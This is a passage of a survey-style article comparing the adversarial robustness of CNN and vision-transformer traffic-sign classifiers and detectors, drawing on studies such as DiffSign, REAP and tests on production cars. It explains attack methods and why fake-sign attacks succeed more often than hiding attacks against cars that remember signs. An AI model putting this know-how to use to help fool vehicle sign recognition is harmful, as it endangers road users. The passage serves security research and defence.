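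### Attacks that cross over better

The low transfer rates from CNNs to transformers come largely from older attack methods. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested many published methods under the same conditions, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows the trend across four of these methods, giving the share of attacked images that each target model misclassified.

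| Method | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (repeated small steps, as in PGD) | 36.5% | 33.6% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM (adds momentum) | 57.9% | 53.4% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| VMI-FGSM (adds averaging over nearby images) | 70.8% | 66.9% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% |
| GRA | 84.6% | 83.5% | 81.9% | 46.3% | 70.9% |

Between the first row and the last, the error rate rose from 7.5% to 46.3% on the ViT and from 15.7% to 70.9% on Swin. All four methods use the same surrogate and the same budget, so the increase is due to the attack methods rather than the targets. A study that used only I-FGSM would have found that attacks designed on a CNN rarely transfer to transformers.

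VMI-FGSM shows how such gains are possible. At each step it computes the gradient at many slightly altered copies of the image, and adds to the ordinary gradient the difference between their average and that gradient:

∇L(x) + [ average of ∇L(x′) over nearby x′ − ∇L(x) ] = average of ∇L(x′) over nearby x′

Averaging tends to cancel directions that raise the loss only at one exact image, leaving those that raise it throughout a neighborhood of that image. The remaining directions are more likely to reflect features that another network also uses. In the earlier algebra, averaging increases p, the share of pixels on which the surrogate and target agree.

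The ViT stayed the hardest target in every row. Swin was easier to attack, and under the plain method it differed little from Inception-v3, a CNN. Swin's transfer rates were closer to those of some CNNs than to the ViT's, as in the patch tests.

Two newer attack methods for photographs build on the difference between fine texture and coarse shape. *Season* (2026) attributes poor transfer from CNNs to ViTs to a conflict between the two kinds of feature. It computes coarse and fine changes separately and keeps them orthogonal so that neither undoes the other. Adding it to eight existing attacks improved transfer to CNNs, ViTs and MLP-type networks. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) alters an image's compressed code inside a generative model instead of its pixels, which produces smooth changes spread over connected areas. With three different CNNs as surrogates, its largest gains over older methods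 were on transformer targets. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks also transfer better when they are computed on adversarially trained surrogates, both within and across model families.

The sign test offers only weak evidence against the idea that smoothness makes attacks transfer from CNNs to transformers. Shadows and light spots are also smooth changes over connected areas, but the transformers did not consistently do worse against them than against hard-edged stickers, relative to the ResNets. On GTSRB, the transformers beat the ResNets by similar margins under shadows and stickers, and on LISA they did worst against stickers. However, shadows do have sharp borders, and the sticker attack differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness.

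An attack "designed on a CNN" can also mean a method developed for CNNs and then rerun on a transformer. *Vision Transformers* took a patch method from CNN person detectors, adapted its loss and computed a new patch for each of four ViT-B/16 classifiers that decide whether a picture shows a person. The success rates ranged from 40.0% to 99.97%. The four classifiers share the same basic design and differ mainly in pre-training. The one pre-trained on ImageNet-21K was the hardest to fool, and one pre-trained without labels, using a method called DINO, was the easiest. The patches were large, at 30% to 60% of the image size. These results show that the method works on transformers, but not whether a patch computed on a CNN would also fool a ViT.

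### DiffSign and one detector with a transformer inside

DiffSign, an attack by Ma and colleagues, comes closest to working on everything. Unlike the usual attack, it leaves real signs alone. The attacker displays an object that people take for graffiti or a logo, but that a detector identifies as a stop sign or a speed limit. A text-to-image model generates the object, and the attack steers the model towards pictures that a CNN detector, YOLO v5, recognizes as the chosen sign. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought they were looking at a real sign.

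The printed pictures succeeded in 83.3% of video frames, averaged over distances, angles, light conditions and two types of sign. This figure appears to describe YOLO v5, the detector on which Ma and colleagues computed the attack, so it doesn't measure transfer. They tested transfer separately on other detectors, of which only DETR contains a transformer, placed after its CNN layers. The table compares success rates for stop signs in an outdoor test, filmed straight on in sunshine, and in a digital simulation. The last column gives the simulated results of SIB, an older attack that sets each pixel individually.

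| Detector | DiffSign, outdoors | DiffSign, simulated | SIB, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v5 (surrogate for DiffSign) | 92% | 82.2% | 0.5% |
| YOLO v3 (surrogate for SIB) | 94% | 92.8% | 98.6% |
| YOLO v4 | 64% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| YOLO v11 | 81% | 84.4% | 3.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 99.9% | 20.4% |
| Mask R-CNN | 98% | 100% | 6.7% |
| SSD | not tested | 81.8% | 1.8% |
| DETR | 99% | 42.0% | 4.3% |

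In DiffSign's simulation, DETR was by far the hardest detector to fool, but outdoors it was easier to fool than every detector except Faster R-CNN. The simulation pasted the picture onto 1,000 varied backgrounds at random sizes, with rotations of up to 15 degrees, while the outdoor test used a single sign position and angle. Attention across the whole scene may have helped DETR reject a stop sign in an unlikely place, but the experiment didn't test this. DiffSign tested only one transformer and got contradictory results, so it doesn't show whether transformers or CNNs are harder to attack.

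In the SIB column, only 4.3% of attacks on DETR succeeded, but SIB did even worse on four of the CNN detectors, so its low rate on DETR does not show that transformers resist attacks from CNN detectors. On YOLO v4, the direct successor of its surrogate, YOLO v3, only 0.9% of attempts succeeded. The pattern fitted YOLO v3 so closely that almost no other network was vulnerable to it.

DiffSign probably transfers better because its pictures keep what detectors use to recognize a stop sign. Ma and colleagues generated pictures from descriptions that left out one feature of the sign at a time. Without the word on the sign, the attack still succeeded in 82% of cases, while only 19% of people recognized a stop sign. Without the octagonal shape, success fell to 62%, and without the red color to 69%. The detector under test evidently relied more on outline and color than on lettering, and a transformer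 trained on stop signs probably learns the same cues. Ma and colleagues say the reasons for the strong transfer remain poorly understood. The two production cars they tested displayed a false sign in 97% of passes, but nobody outside the companies knows whether those cars run CNNs or transformers, so the result can't be attributed to either.

### Why low transfer is different from resistance

Mahmood and colleagues showed that a network can resist attacks computed on another network and still be defenceless against attacks computed on itself. Attacks computed on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 on 23.8% of the ImageNet pictures. PGD computed on ViT-B/16 itself, at the same budget, reduced its accuracy to 0.0%, and ResNet-50 also fell to 0.0% under its own attack. The transformer resisted the ResNet's attacks only because the two networks differ.

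An attacker can get around the mismatch between the CNN and the ViT without having the ViT's weights. RayS, a search method that needs only the predicted label, cut accuracy on ImageNet to 1.6% for ViT-B/16 and 3.1% for ResNet-50, using up to 10,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 kept more accuracy than ResNet-56 (8.2% against 0.8%). Someone testing a sticker against the classifier in a parked car can't run thousands of queries per image, so the transformer's advantage against attacks designed on a CNN may still have practical value on the road.

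Low transfer also doesn't mean that the two families have no weaknesses in common. Mahmood and colleagues built an attack that follows both kinds of network at once. At each step it moves the image along the sign of

α₁ · (gradient of the CNN's loss) + α₂ · (attention map × gradient of the ViT's loss)

where the attention map gives more weight to the parts of the image that the ViT attends to, and α₁ and α₂ balance the two networks. The balance turned out to be delicate. With equal weights on ImageNet, the attack left a large BiT with 0.2% accuracy but a large ViT with 56.7%, because the CNN's gradient drowned out the other. With α₁ = 0.01 and α₂ = 0.99, it left them with 12.0% and 13.3%. For most pictures, then, some change within the same budget fools both networks. An attack on a single network has no reason to look for it, and so usually finds a change that fools only that network.

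The accuracy that MohajerAnsari and colleagues measured under transferred attacks is an upper limit on how well their sign classifiers would do against attacks designed for them. We don't know how much worse ViT-B/16 would do against stickers computed for it, or whether the ResNets' accuracy would fall as far. The ranking of the two families could change, as it did for one pair of networks on photographs when Lovisotto and colleagues used a stronger patch attack.

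No one has yet tested traffic sign attacks in the other direction, by computing shadows, light spots and stickers on a transformer and then showing them to both CNNs and transformers. On ImageNet, attacks computed on ViTs transferred to ResNets about twice as often as attacks computed on ResNets transferred to ViTs, and Li and colleagues recommend transformers as surrogates for that reason. The small CNNs that sign researchers have used since 2017 may be weak surrogates, in which case the published transfer results overstate the robustness of both families.

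## Do the differences survive printed signs, moving cameras and complete driving systems?

Nobody has shown that the differences between transformers and CNNs survive these conditions. Researchers have filmed altered signs from moving cars and run the video through CNN classifiers, but they do not appear to have done the same with transformer classifiers. Most of the transformers they have tested under realistic conditions are detectors, and which architecture ranks higher in those tests depends on the sign's shape, the distance and how errors are counted. Most of the production cars that researchers have examined also keep a sign in memory after recognizing it once, which further complicates the comparison.

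### What reaches the network

An attacker computes a change δ, but the network never receives δ itself. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, a benchmark of physical attacks, write the altered image in a form that simplifies to

x + C(P(δ))

where P covers everything that happens when the pattern becomes a physical object, and C everything that happens when a camera records it. Neither depends on the network, so the architecture can matter only through its response to whatever is left of the pattern.

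Printing removes part of an adversarial pattern because printers reproduce a limited range of colors and blur the finest detail. Kim and colleagues found that, on photographs, CNNs are more vulnerable than transformers to high-frequency changes, which are the fine details. If the same is true of traffic signs, printing may remove more of what fools a CNN, but nobody seems to have checked this with printed signs.

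Distance removes much more detail. A sign W metres wide at a distance of D metres appears about f·W/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view has an f of about 1,660, so a 75-centimetre sign is 25 pixels wide at 50 metres and 125 pixels wide at 10 metres. After the sign is enlarged to 224×224, each 16×16 square of a ViT holds the content of about three camera pixels at 50 metres and about 80 at 10 metres. An attacker can therefore hope to capture the ViT's attention with a finely tuned square only late in the approach. The photographs of printed stickers that MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested on ResNets and transformers were taken from at most 4.58 metres away, which leaves most of the approach untested.

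A detector can also seem robust because it is bad at detecting distant objects. When Ma and colleagues filmed their DiffSign poster, which imitates a stop sign, YOLO v4 and DETR both detected it as a stop sign in every frame taken within 10 metres. Between 25 and 30 metres, YOLO v4 did so in 17% of frames and DETR in 97%. Ma and colleagues suspect that YOLO v4 is bad at detecting small objects. Faster R-CNN, another CNN detector, was fooled in 100% of frames at that range, so the CNN detectors weren't consistently harder to fool than DETR, which uses a transformer.

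A change of angle squeezes the sign and moves a sticker relative to a transformer's token grid. Lighting changes the sticker's brightness and contrast. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, in *REAP* (2023), measured the effect of both with a program that draws a patch onto signs in real street photographs. For lighting, it replaces each pixel value P of the patch with

αP + β

and estimates α and β from the sign already in the photograph. If the dark parts of a shaded sign measure 0.2 and the bright parts 0.5, then α = 0.3 and β = 0.2. Black in the attacker's pattern becomes 0.2, white becomes 0.5, and the pattern keeps 30% of its contrast.

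Lighting mattered far more than perspective, and a test that ignores lighting makes the attack look much stronger than it is. Under attack, Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 53.2 when the program applied both effects, 49.9 when it only moved and scaled the patch instead of tilting it with the sign, and 39.3 when it left out the lighting. For YOLOF, also a CNN detector, the three figures were 47.4, 46.0 and 30.6.

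Architecture could matter at this step, since the ViT in Yu and colleagues' sign benchmark did worse than the ResNet under fog and strong brightening. But the physical evidence on lighting comes from CNNs, and it varies with the sign. On YOLO v5, Ma and colleagues' stop sign poster succeeded in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night, while their speed limit poster stayed above 96% in all conditions.

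The camera then adds noise, motion blur and compression. Yu and colleagues' ViT classified noisy signs much more accurately than their ResNet, but noise also disrupts part of the attacker's pattern, which may help either network. Hingun and colleagues used expectation over transformation, with random color shifts and noise, to prepare the patch for such changes, but it made almost no difference. Faster R-CNN missed 15.4% of signs with the ordinary patch and 15.4% to 16.1% with the prepared patches.

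### Eleven CNNs and a drive from 50 metres

In *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions* (2022), Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues trained 11 CNNs on GTSRB to test how much harm ordinary stickers can do. They matched each sticker's brightness, contrast and blur to the photograph, then placed the stickers on five kinds of sign. The attacker could choose stickers from a fixed collection and decide where to put them, but could not design a new pattern.

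Random placement did little harm, even with five stickers or a fifth of the sign covered. The strongest method tried each sticker at 100 random positions, kept the position that raised the network's error most, then repeated the search for the next sticker. The table shows accuracy on signs with stickers placed this way. The last column shows each network's average accuracy when the stickers were placed to fool one of the other ten networks.

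| Network | Stickers placed for this network | Stickers placed for the other ten |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| VGG16 | 35.9% | 51.3% |
| WideResNet-101 | 23.4% | 34.2% |
| InceptionV3 | 21.0% | 32.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 20.7% | 34.2% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 19.7% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 19.5% | 41.2% |
| WideResNet-50 | 19.4% | 44.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.4% | 42.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 16.6% | 39.2% |
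| ResNet-18 | 8.6% | 38.9% |

The VGG networks were the most robust and ResNet-18 the least, with 30 points between the extremes. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues compared ResNets with transformers on GTSRB, the two families' averages were never much more than ten points apart. The attacks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the choice of CNN can matter more than the choice between a CNN and a transformer. Bayzidi and colleagues tested no transformer, so we don't know where one would rank in this table.

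ResNet-18's last place also depends on the attacker knowing which network they are attacking. When stickers were placed to fool other networks, ResNet-18 did better than InceptionV3, both ResNeXts and WideResNet-101.

For the field test, Bayzidi and colleagues put stickers on real signs and filmed them with a phone on the dashboard while driving towards them from 50 metres away. They compared their placed stickers with RP2 and with a universal adversarial patch, a conspicuous pattern meant to work anywhere on an object. The table gives average accuracy over two CNNs, or three for the children crossing sign.

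| Sign | 30 km/h | Yield | Stop | No entry | Children crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.9% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Universal patch | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| RP2 | 29.2% | 67.1% | 100% | 72.0% | 1.1% |
| Placed ordinary stickers | 0.7% | 2.6% | 100% | 5.2% | 0.7% |

The ordinary stickers were the most effective attack, although they covered less of the sign (18%) than RP2 (20%) or the universal patch (24%). Bayzidi and colleagues inspected the results and concluded that RP2 had worked by covering important features, such as the 3 in "30", rather than through its computed pattern. If they are right, architecture may matter less on the road than in the laboratory, because covering a digit works against both CNNs and ViTs, while capturing a ViT's attention depends on the pattern surviving road conditions. However, they tested only a few hand-picked CNNs,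 and a pattern computed for a ViT might survive those conditions better.

No attack fooled the networks on the stop sign, although Eykholt and colleagues' stickers had fooled LISA-CNN on that sign. Bayzidi and colleagues point out that GTSRB contains no other sign with a similar shape, so their networks could recognize a stop sign from its outline even when stickers hid some of the letters. The choice of signs in the training data can therefore determine whether an attack works. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner found that drive-through results also depend on how visible the pattern is.

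### Detectors with and without attention

If the detector misses a sign, the classifier's architecture is irrelevant. Many systems don't have a separate classifier, because detectors such as YOLO both find and classify signs.

The REAP benchmark contains 14,651 signs from street photographs taken around the world. Hingun and colleagues tested three detectors on it. Faster R-CNN and YOLOF were built on ResNet-50, but DINO did use attention. According to the appendix of *REAP*, its backbone, the part that extracts features from the image, was Swin-T, and a transformer then turned those features into detections. (It has nothing to do with the pre-training method of the same name.)

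The attacker had full access to each detector and computed one patch for each kind of sign. The small patch measured 10×10 inches, the medium one 10×20 inches, and the large attack used two medium patches. Hingun and colleagues compared the realistic rendering with a simpler simulation, of a kind common in earlier work, that pastes one standard picture of a sign onto random backgrounds. The table gives the share of previously detected signs that the detector missed or misclassified because of the patch. The signs are grouped into 11 classes by shape and size.

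| Patch and rendering | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, simple | 73.1% | 88.6% | 56.9% |
| Small, realistic | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% |
| Medium, simple | 88.3% | 91.1% | 72.6% |
| Medium, realistic | 56.1% | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Large, simple | 99.6% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Large, realistic | 82.0% | 86.1% | 83.5% |

Realistic rendering cut the small patch's success by about half and changed the differences between the detectors. In the simple simulation, the small patch fooled YOLOF far more often than it fooled Faster R-CNN, but in realistic scenes it fooled both about equally often. DINO was harder to fool than the other detectors when patches were small or medium, but not when they were large.

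That lead depends on the shape of the sign. On octagonal signs, the small patch succeeded against DINO only 2.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for Faster R-CNN and 18.6% for YOLOF. On square signs, it succeeded against DINO 92.3% of the time, more often than against Faster R-CNN (80.1%) or YOLOF (65.6%). An evaluation limited to stop signs, the usual target in this field, would have made the transformer look almost immune.

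The ranking changes again in the full version of the benchmark, which has 100 specific kinds of sign. The small patch raised the share of missed signs by 11.1 points for Faster R-CNN, 15.2 for YOLOF and 17.9 for DINO, which makes DINO the easiest to fool. But DINO is the hardest to fool by average precision, which fell by 13.5 points for Faster R-CNN, 11.3 for YOLOF and 7.8 for DINO. A sign counts as missed if the detector's confidence falls below one fixed threshold, while average precision combines the results over many thresholds. DINO may often have still detected the sign, but with confidence just below its threshold.

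None of these gaps can be confidently attributed to attention. DINO's backbone was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger dataset than the ImageNet-1k used for the two ResNets, and the three detectors also differ in how they turn features into detections. The attack's objective didn't target attention, and a similar omission made some transformers look too robust in the patch tests by Lovisotto and colleagues. The photographs are real, but the patches were added digitally. Hingun and colleagues checked the rendering against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs with and without a printed patch, but they didn't film any signs from a moving car.

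Lian and colleagues compared many more detectors, 40 based on CNNs and eight on transformers. They used a driving simulator, which let them change the attack while keeping the weather, distance and camera angle the same. Most of their results concern vehicles and pedestrians. The more robust detectors included EfficientNet, RTMDet and the YOLO series among the CNNs, and DDQ among the transformers. Most attacks had trouble with the newest detectors, which Lian and colleagues attribute to attack methods not keeping up with new detectors. If a new transformer is harder to attack than an old CNN, the reason could therefore be its age rather than its use of attention.

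The most direct test with printed patches is by Wang, Elhenawy and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of CNN and Vision Transformer Object Detectors*. They tested YOLO11m and RT-DETR-50, which they treat as the CNN and the vision transformer respectively, on photographs from *APRICOT* (2019) of real scenes containing printed patches.

| Measure | YOLO11m | RT-DETR-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy, first score | 0.15 | 0.17 |
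| Detection accuracy, second score | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Robust detections | 1,052 | 1,417 |
| Misclassifications | 123 | 406 |

RT-DETR-50 also had a precision of 0.317, slightly higher than YOLO11m's. Wang, Elhenawy and colleagues see a trade-off, since the transformer still recognizes more objects despite the patch but the CNN gives fewer wrong labels. RT-DETR-50 made 1.35 times as many robust detections as YOLO11m and 3.3 times as many misclassifications. If the two counts don't overlap, wrong labels make up 22% of their combined total for RT-DETR-50 and 10% for YOLO11m. A wrong label may be worse than none for a sign reader, so the transformer's higher accuracy is not clearly an advantage.

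These figures are not a reliable guide to sign classifiers, because the APRICOT photographs show general scenes and the detectors had to find objects as well as name them. The counts describe performance with patches present, so they don't separate errors caused by the patches from errors each detector would have made anyway. The patches are also several years older than both detectors, so this tests how well attacks made against other models transfer. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) notes that APRICOT doesn't sort its 60 kinds of patch by type of detector, which makes it harder to tell whether they work better against one family.

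The labels "CNN" and "transformer" are imprecise here too. RT-DETR normally extracts features with a CNN and then applies attention, and YOLO11 contains a small self-attention block. The experiment therefore compares two mixed designs, and the small differences in accuracy are weak evidence about either family.

### When the car remembers the sign

A driving system captures a sign in dozens of frames and must combine those readings into one decision. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks against that whole process in four recent cars from leading brands in the United States. Two of the cars recognized stop signs and three recognized speed limits.

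The team reproduced three attacks that hide a sign from a detector, computed each on YOLO v5 and on Faster R-CNN, and drove each car past the printed results three times. Of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate model, car and sign, 28 never worked. The other two worked in all three runs, both against the same car's stop sign function. Success on research models was a poor guide to success on cars. The overall success rate on the cars was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Yet one of the two successful attacks was RP2, for which the original paper had reported only 18.9%.

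In a separate experiment, the researchers parked each car, displayed a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Wang, Xie and colleagues call this spatial memorization, meaning that the car stores the sign with its location and forgets it only after passing that location.

Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to read and store a sign, and let f₁ to fₘ be the attack's success rate in each stretch. To hide a sign, the attack must succeed in every stretch. To make a false sign appear, it needs to succeed only once. The chances of success are then

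hiding: f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

Suppose that an attack succeeds against network A in 60% of frames in each of three stretches, and against network B in 95%, 80% and 5%. Both networks average 60%, so an ordinary comparison would show no difference. But hiding a sign requires success in all three stretches, which happens 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time against A and 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 3.8% against B, so B is harder to attack. With the same success rates, a false sign needs to succeed in only one stretch, which happens 93.6% of the time against A and 99.1% against B, so B is slightly easier to attack.

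Architecture could therefore affect the distances at which a network fails, even if the average failure rate stays the same. If a ViT were vulnerable only at close range, where a sticker can fill whole tokens, the driving system would already have stored the correct sign from farther away. Nobody has published separate failure rates by distance for CNN and transformer sign classifiers.

Measured success rates vary enough with distance to matter. When the attacker had full access to YOLO v2, the RP2 sticker hid a stop sign in 100% of frames at 25 to 30 metres but only 10% at 5 to 10 metres. Its average success rate was 56.8%, but its estimated rate against a system with memory was 6.6%. The same estimate for the SIB attack was 45.1% for the version that hides signs and 87.6% for the version that makes false signs appear. This gap helps explain why Ma and colleagues' false signs worked in 97%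 of passes on two production cars while attacks that hide signs mostly failed.

The formula treats the stretches as independent, but if glare or a badly printed color spoils an attack in one stretch, it will probably spoil it in the others too. Hiding attacks would then succeed more often than the formula predicts, and appearing attacks less often.

Speed also matters, because a slow car has more time to detect the sign. A car covers the last 30 metres in about 13 seconds at 5 mph and about two seconds at 35 mph. If storing a sign takes one second, a hiding attack must work in every one of those seconds. An attack that works 90% of the time in each second would succeed in 24% of approaches at 5 mph and 82% at 35 mph. Wang, Xie and colleagues drove at 5 mph for safety, so their tests may understate the risk from hiding attacks in normal traffic.

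However, memory can't be the whole reason the attacks failed. The one car without it resisted all six altered stop signs, and the only car the attacks fooled had it. Differences between the surrogates and the cars' own networks probably matter at least as much.

The researchers also applied their estimate to six detectors that had not been used to compute the attacks. Two of them, DETR and YOLOS, use transformers, and YOLOS is almost a plain ViT. These tests used printed stop signs outdoors at up to 30 metres, so they are close to the missing comparison. But the published rates, 39.1% by the ordinary measure and 12.6% with memory taken into account, are averages over all six detectors. Separate figures for each detector would be more useful here than most of the laboratory comparisons.

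Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that the outcome of an attack meant to make a system misread a sign depends on whether a later reading replaces the stored one. They didn't test such attacks, which are the ones that matter for a classifier. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work from far away, where the sign looks small and only coarse changes are visible. If the car uses its last reading of a speed limit, the attack has to work close up, where a detailed sticker might capture a ViT's attention. Which of two classifiers is harder to attack could therefore depend on how the car stores its readings.

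### What production cars run

Little is public about the networks that read signs in production cars, and the studies of commercial systems don't show whether they use transformers. Wang, Xie and colleagues found evidence of camera-based sign recognition in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. For 12 of those 13, the websites and manuals mention only the camera as the source of sign information. They don't describe the network that reads the signs, and the researchers know of no general way to reverse-engineer these closed systems.

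CNNs need less computing power, which gives carmakers a reason to keep using them, though a weaker one than before. Ultralytics, which develops YOLO11, promotes it in *YOLO11 vs RTDETRv2* for small devices with little computing power, and presents RTDETRv2 as Baidu's effort to make transformers fast enough for real-time use. A new car could use either kind of network. The car that failed to see two altered stop signs may run a CNN, a transformer or a mixture, so its failure isn't evidence for or against either.

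## Is the architecture responsible, or the training and the choice of models?

Training and the choice of models explain much of what looks like an effect of architecture. Two CNNs can differ more in how well they withstand attacks than a CNN and a transformer do, and so can two copies of one CNN trained on different signs. On photographs, CNNs matched transformers on several robustness tests once researchers trained them better or redesigned them. The ViT's weakness to a single small patch is the most likely to be a real effect of attention, because it also appeared in the pairs of networks that Gu and colleagues trained in the same way. Nobody has yet run an experiment on traffic signs that could separate these causes.

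### A weak CNN makes its rival look strong

To show that attention protects a sign classifier, researchers need a CNN for comparison, and attack studies have usually used LISA-CNN or GTSRB-CNN. Pavlitska and colleagues checked whether these two are typical. They trained them, along with CNN-STN and five general-purpose CNNs, on LISA and on GTSRB, using the same settings and 32×32 images throughout. They then computed an attack pattern for each network in two versions, one inconspicuous and one clearly visible.

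The two sign networks were not typical of convolutional networks. On a LISA stop sign, the inconspicuous pattern made LISA-CNN predict "speed limit 45" with 95% confidence and GTSRB-CNN with 80%. EfficientNet-B0 made the same error with 47% confidence, DenseNet-121 with 35% and ResNet18 with 31%, while MobileNetv2 and ShuffleNetv2 resisted both versions of the pattern. Size doesn't explain the difference, since GTSRB-CNN has 16.5 million parameters and MobileNetv2 has 3.5 million. Accuracy without an attack doesn't explain it either, since LISA-CNN and MobileNetv2 both scored 99.71% on LISA.

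MobileNetv2, which has no attention, resisted the attack that completely fooled LISA-CNN in this test. If a ViT had given the same results as MobileNetv2 and been compared only with LISA-CNN, a paper might well have credited attention for the ViT's resistance.

The filmed drive-through tests covered only the three sign-specific networks. The table gives the share of frames in which each network classified the printed stop sign as the label the attacker chose.

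| Network | Trained on LISA, inconspicuous | Trained on LISA, visible | Trained on GTSRB, inconspicuous | Trained on GTSRB, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 52.0% | 61.0% | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If a ViT were fooled in 30% of frames, its rate would be 70 percentage points lower than LISA-CNN's in the first column and 22 points lower than GTSRB-CNN's, but 30 points higher than CNN-STN's. The measured difference between a transformer and a CNN would therefore depend on which CNN was used.

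In the first row, LISA-CNN gave the attacker's label in every frame after training on LISA, but in 1.7% of frames after training on GTSRB. The architecture was the same both times, so it can't explain any of the difference. Pavlitska and colleagues suspect that LISA's small size makes networks trained on it easier to attack. The attacker's pattern also changed with the dataset, however, so the training images may not account for the whole difference.

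The general CNNs may be less resistant than they appear. Pavlitska and colleagues used the same attack settings for all eight networks, and the visible version of the attack dropped the penalties on color and strength when it computed the final pattern. An attack with so few constraints should normally succeed, so when it fails, as it did on MobileNetv2, the settings are a more likely cause than the network.

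Results from Ji and colleagues give that suspicion some support, because a MobileNet was the easiest target in their test. Their TSEP-Attack computes a ring-shaped patch along the edge of a sign, covering on average less than a tenth of the image. They tested it on four CNNs with 265 images from the TSRD dataset, at 128×128 pixels, and counted any wrong label as a success. They also printed the patches computed on GTSRB-CNN and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away.

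| Network | Lowest success rate during patch training | Highest | Printed patches made for GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN | 31.4% | 84.1% | 78.3% |
| MobileNetV3 | 52.1% | 92.0% | 43.3% |
| ResNet18 | 40.4% | 89.2% | 46.7% |
| ResNet50 | 44.1% | 80.1% | 51.7% |

Pavlitska and colleagues found GTSRB-CNN easy to attack, but here it was harder to fool than MobileNetV3 and ResNet18. The two studies don't contradict each other outright, because they differ in the MobileNet version, the dataset, the image size and the attacker's goal. Still, GTSRB-CNN's weakness evidently varies with the setup, so a comparison can't be corrected for it by a fixed amount. The ranking also depends on when the attack stops. GTSRB-CNN had the lowest minimum attack success and ResNet50 the lowest maximum, and success against ResNet50 and MobileNetV3 was still rising when the patch training ended.

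The last column shows another way a comparison can make a transformer look more robust than it is. GTSRB-CNN was attacked with patches made for it, while the other networks were attacked with patches made for something else. Under those conditions, ResNet50 came out 27 points ahead of GTSRB-CNN, even though it doesn't use attention. A study that computes its stickers on GTSRB-CNN and also uses it as the CNN for comparison would give a transformer the same kind of advantage.

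Traffic sign researchers still often test attacks only on CNNs. *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applied simulated shadows, patches of light and obstructions to sign-specific networks and general CNNs. Networks with a spatial transformer were the most resistant, especially to changes in lighting. Despite the name, these networks are CNNs, not vision transformers. The result may not hold for other attacks, since the same kind of module did not protect the GTSRB version of CNN-STN from the visible pattern in the drive-through.

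### Pretraining and model size

LISA-CNN usually learns from only a few thousand signs, while a sign ViT normally starts from weights trained on at least a million photographs. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of such pretraining by comparing ViTs and ResNets pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images and then adapted to ImageNet.

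Whether ViTs or ResNets did better on corrupted photographs depended on the amount of pretraining data. ViTs pretrained on the smallest dataset did worse than ResNets of similar size. With pretraining on 300 million images, the ViTs did better against most kinds of corruption, and increasing model size helped them more than it helped the ResNets. Comparing the models using only one of these datasets would therefore have led to a misleading conclusion about architecture.

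Under white-box attacks with a budget of 1/255, by contrast, the ViTs were more robust than ResNets of equal size when both had the least pretraining, particularly against PGD. With the middle amount of pretraining, the ResNets were more robust against the single-step FGSM and the ViTs against PGD. More pretraining generally made both kinds of network more robust, so a pretrained ViT would be more robust than a CNN trained from scratch even if attention itself added no robustness.

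Differences in model size also make it harder to tell whether the architecture is responsible. Bai and colleagues point out that early studies compared ResNet-50, which has 25 million parameters, with ViT-B, which has 86 million. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that larger networks tended to resist attacks better, so part of ViT-B's lead in those studies may have come from its size.

Matching models by parameter count only roughly makes a comparison fair. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, give the example of ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16, which have 307 and 305 million parameters. ViT-L/16 is more accurate, and it needs four times as much computation per image because it cuts the image into smaller squares. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) found no correlation between parameter count and a measure of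 how far a network relies on robust features.

The size of the squares can matter for robustness too. Bhojanapalli and colleagues let an attacker rotate photographs by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to 16 pixels. ViTs with 16×16 squares were about as robust as comparable ResNets, but those with 32×32 squares were clearly less robust. The ViT in Yu and colleagues' sign benchmark has 32×32 squares, so if it did poorly under a change of viewpoint, ViT-B/16 would not necessarily do poorly too.

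### The argument over ImageNet

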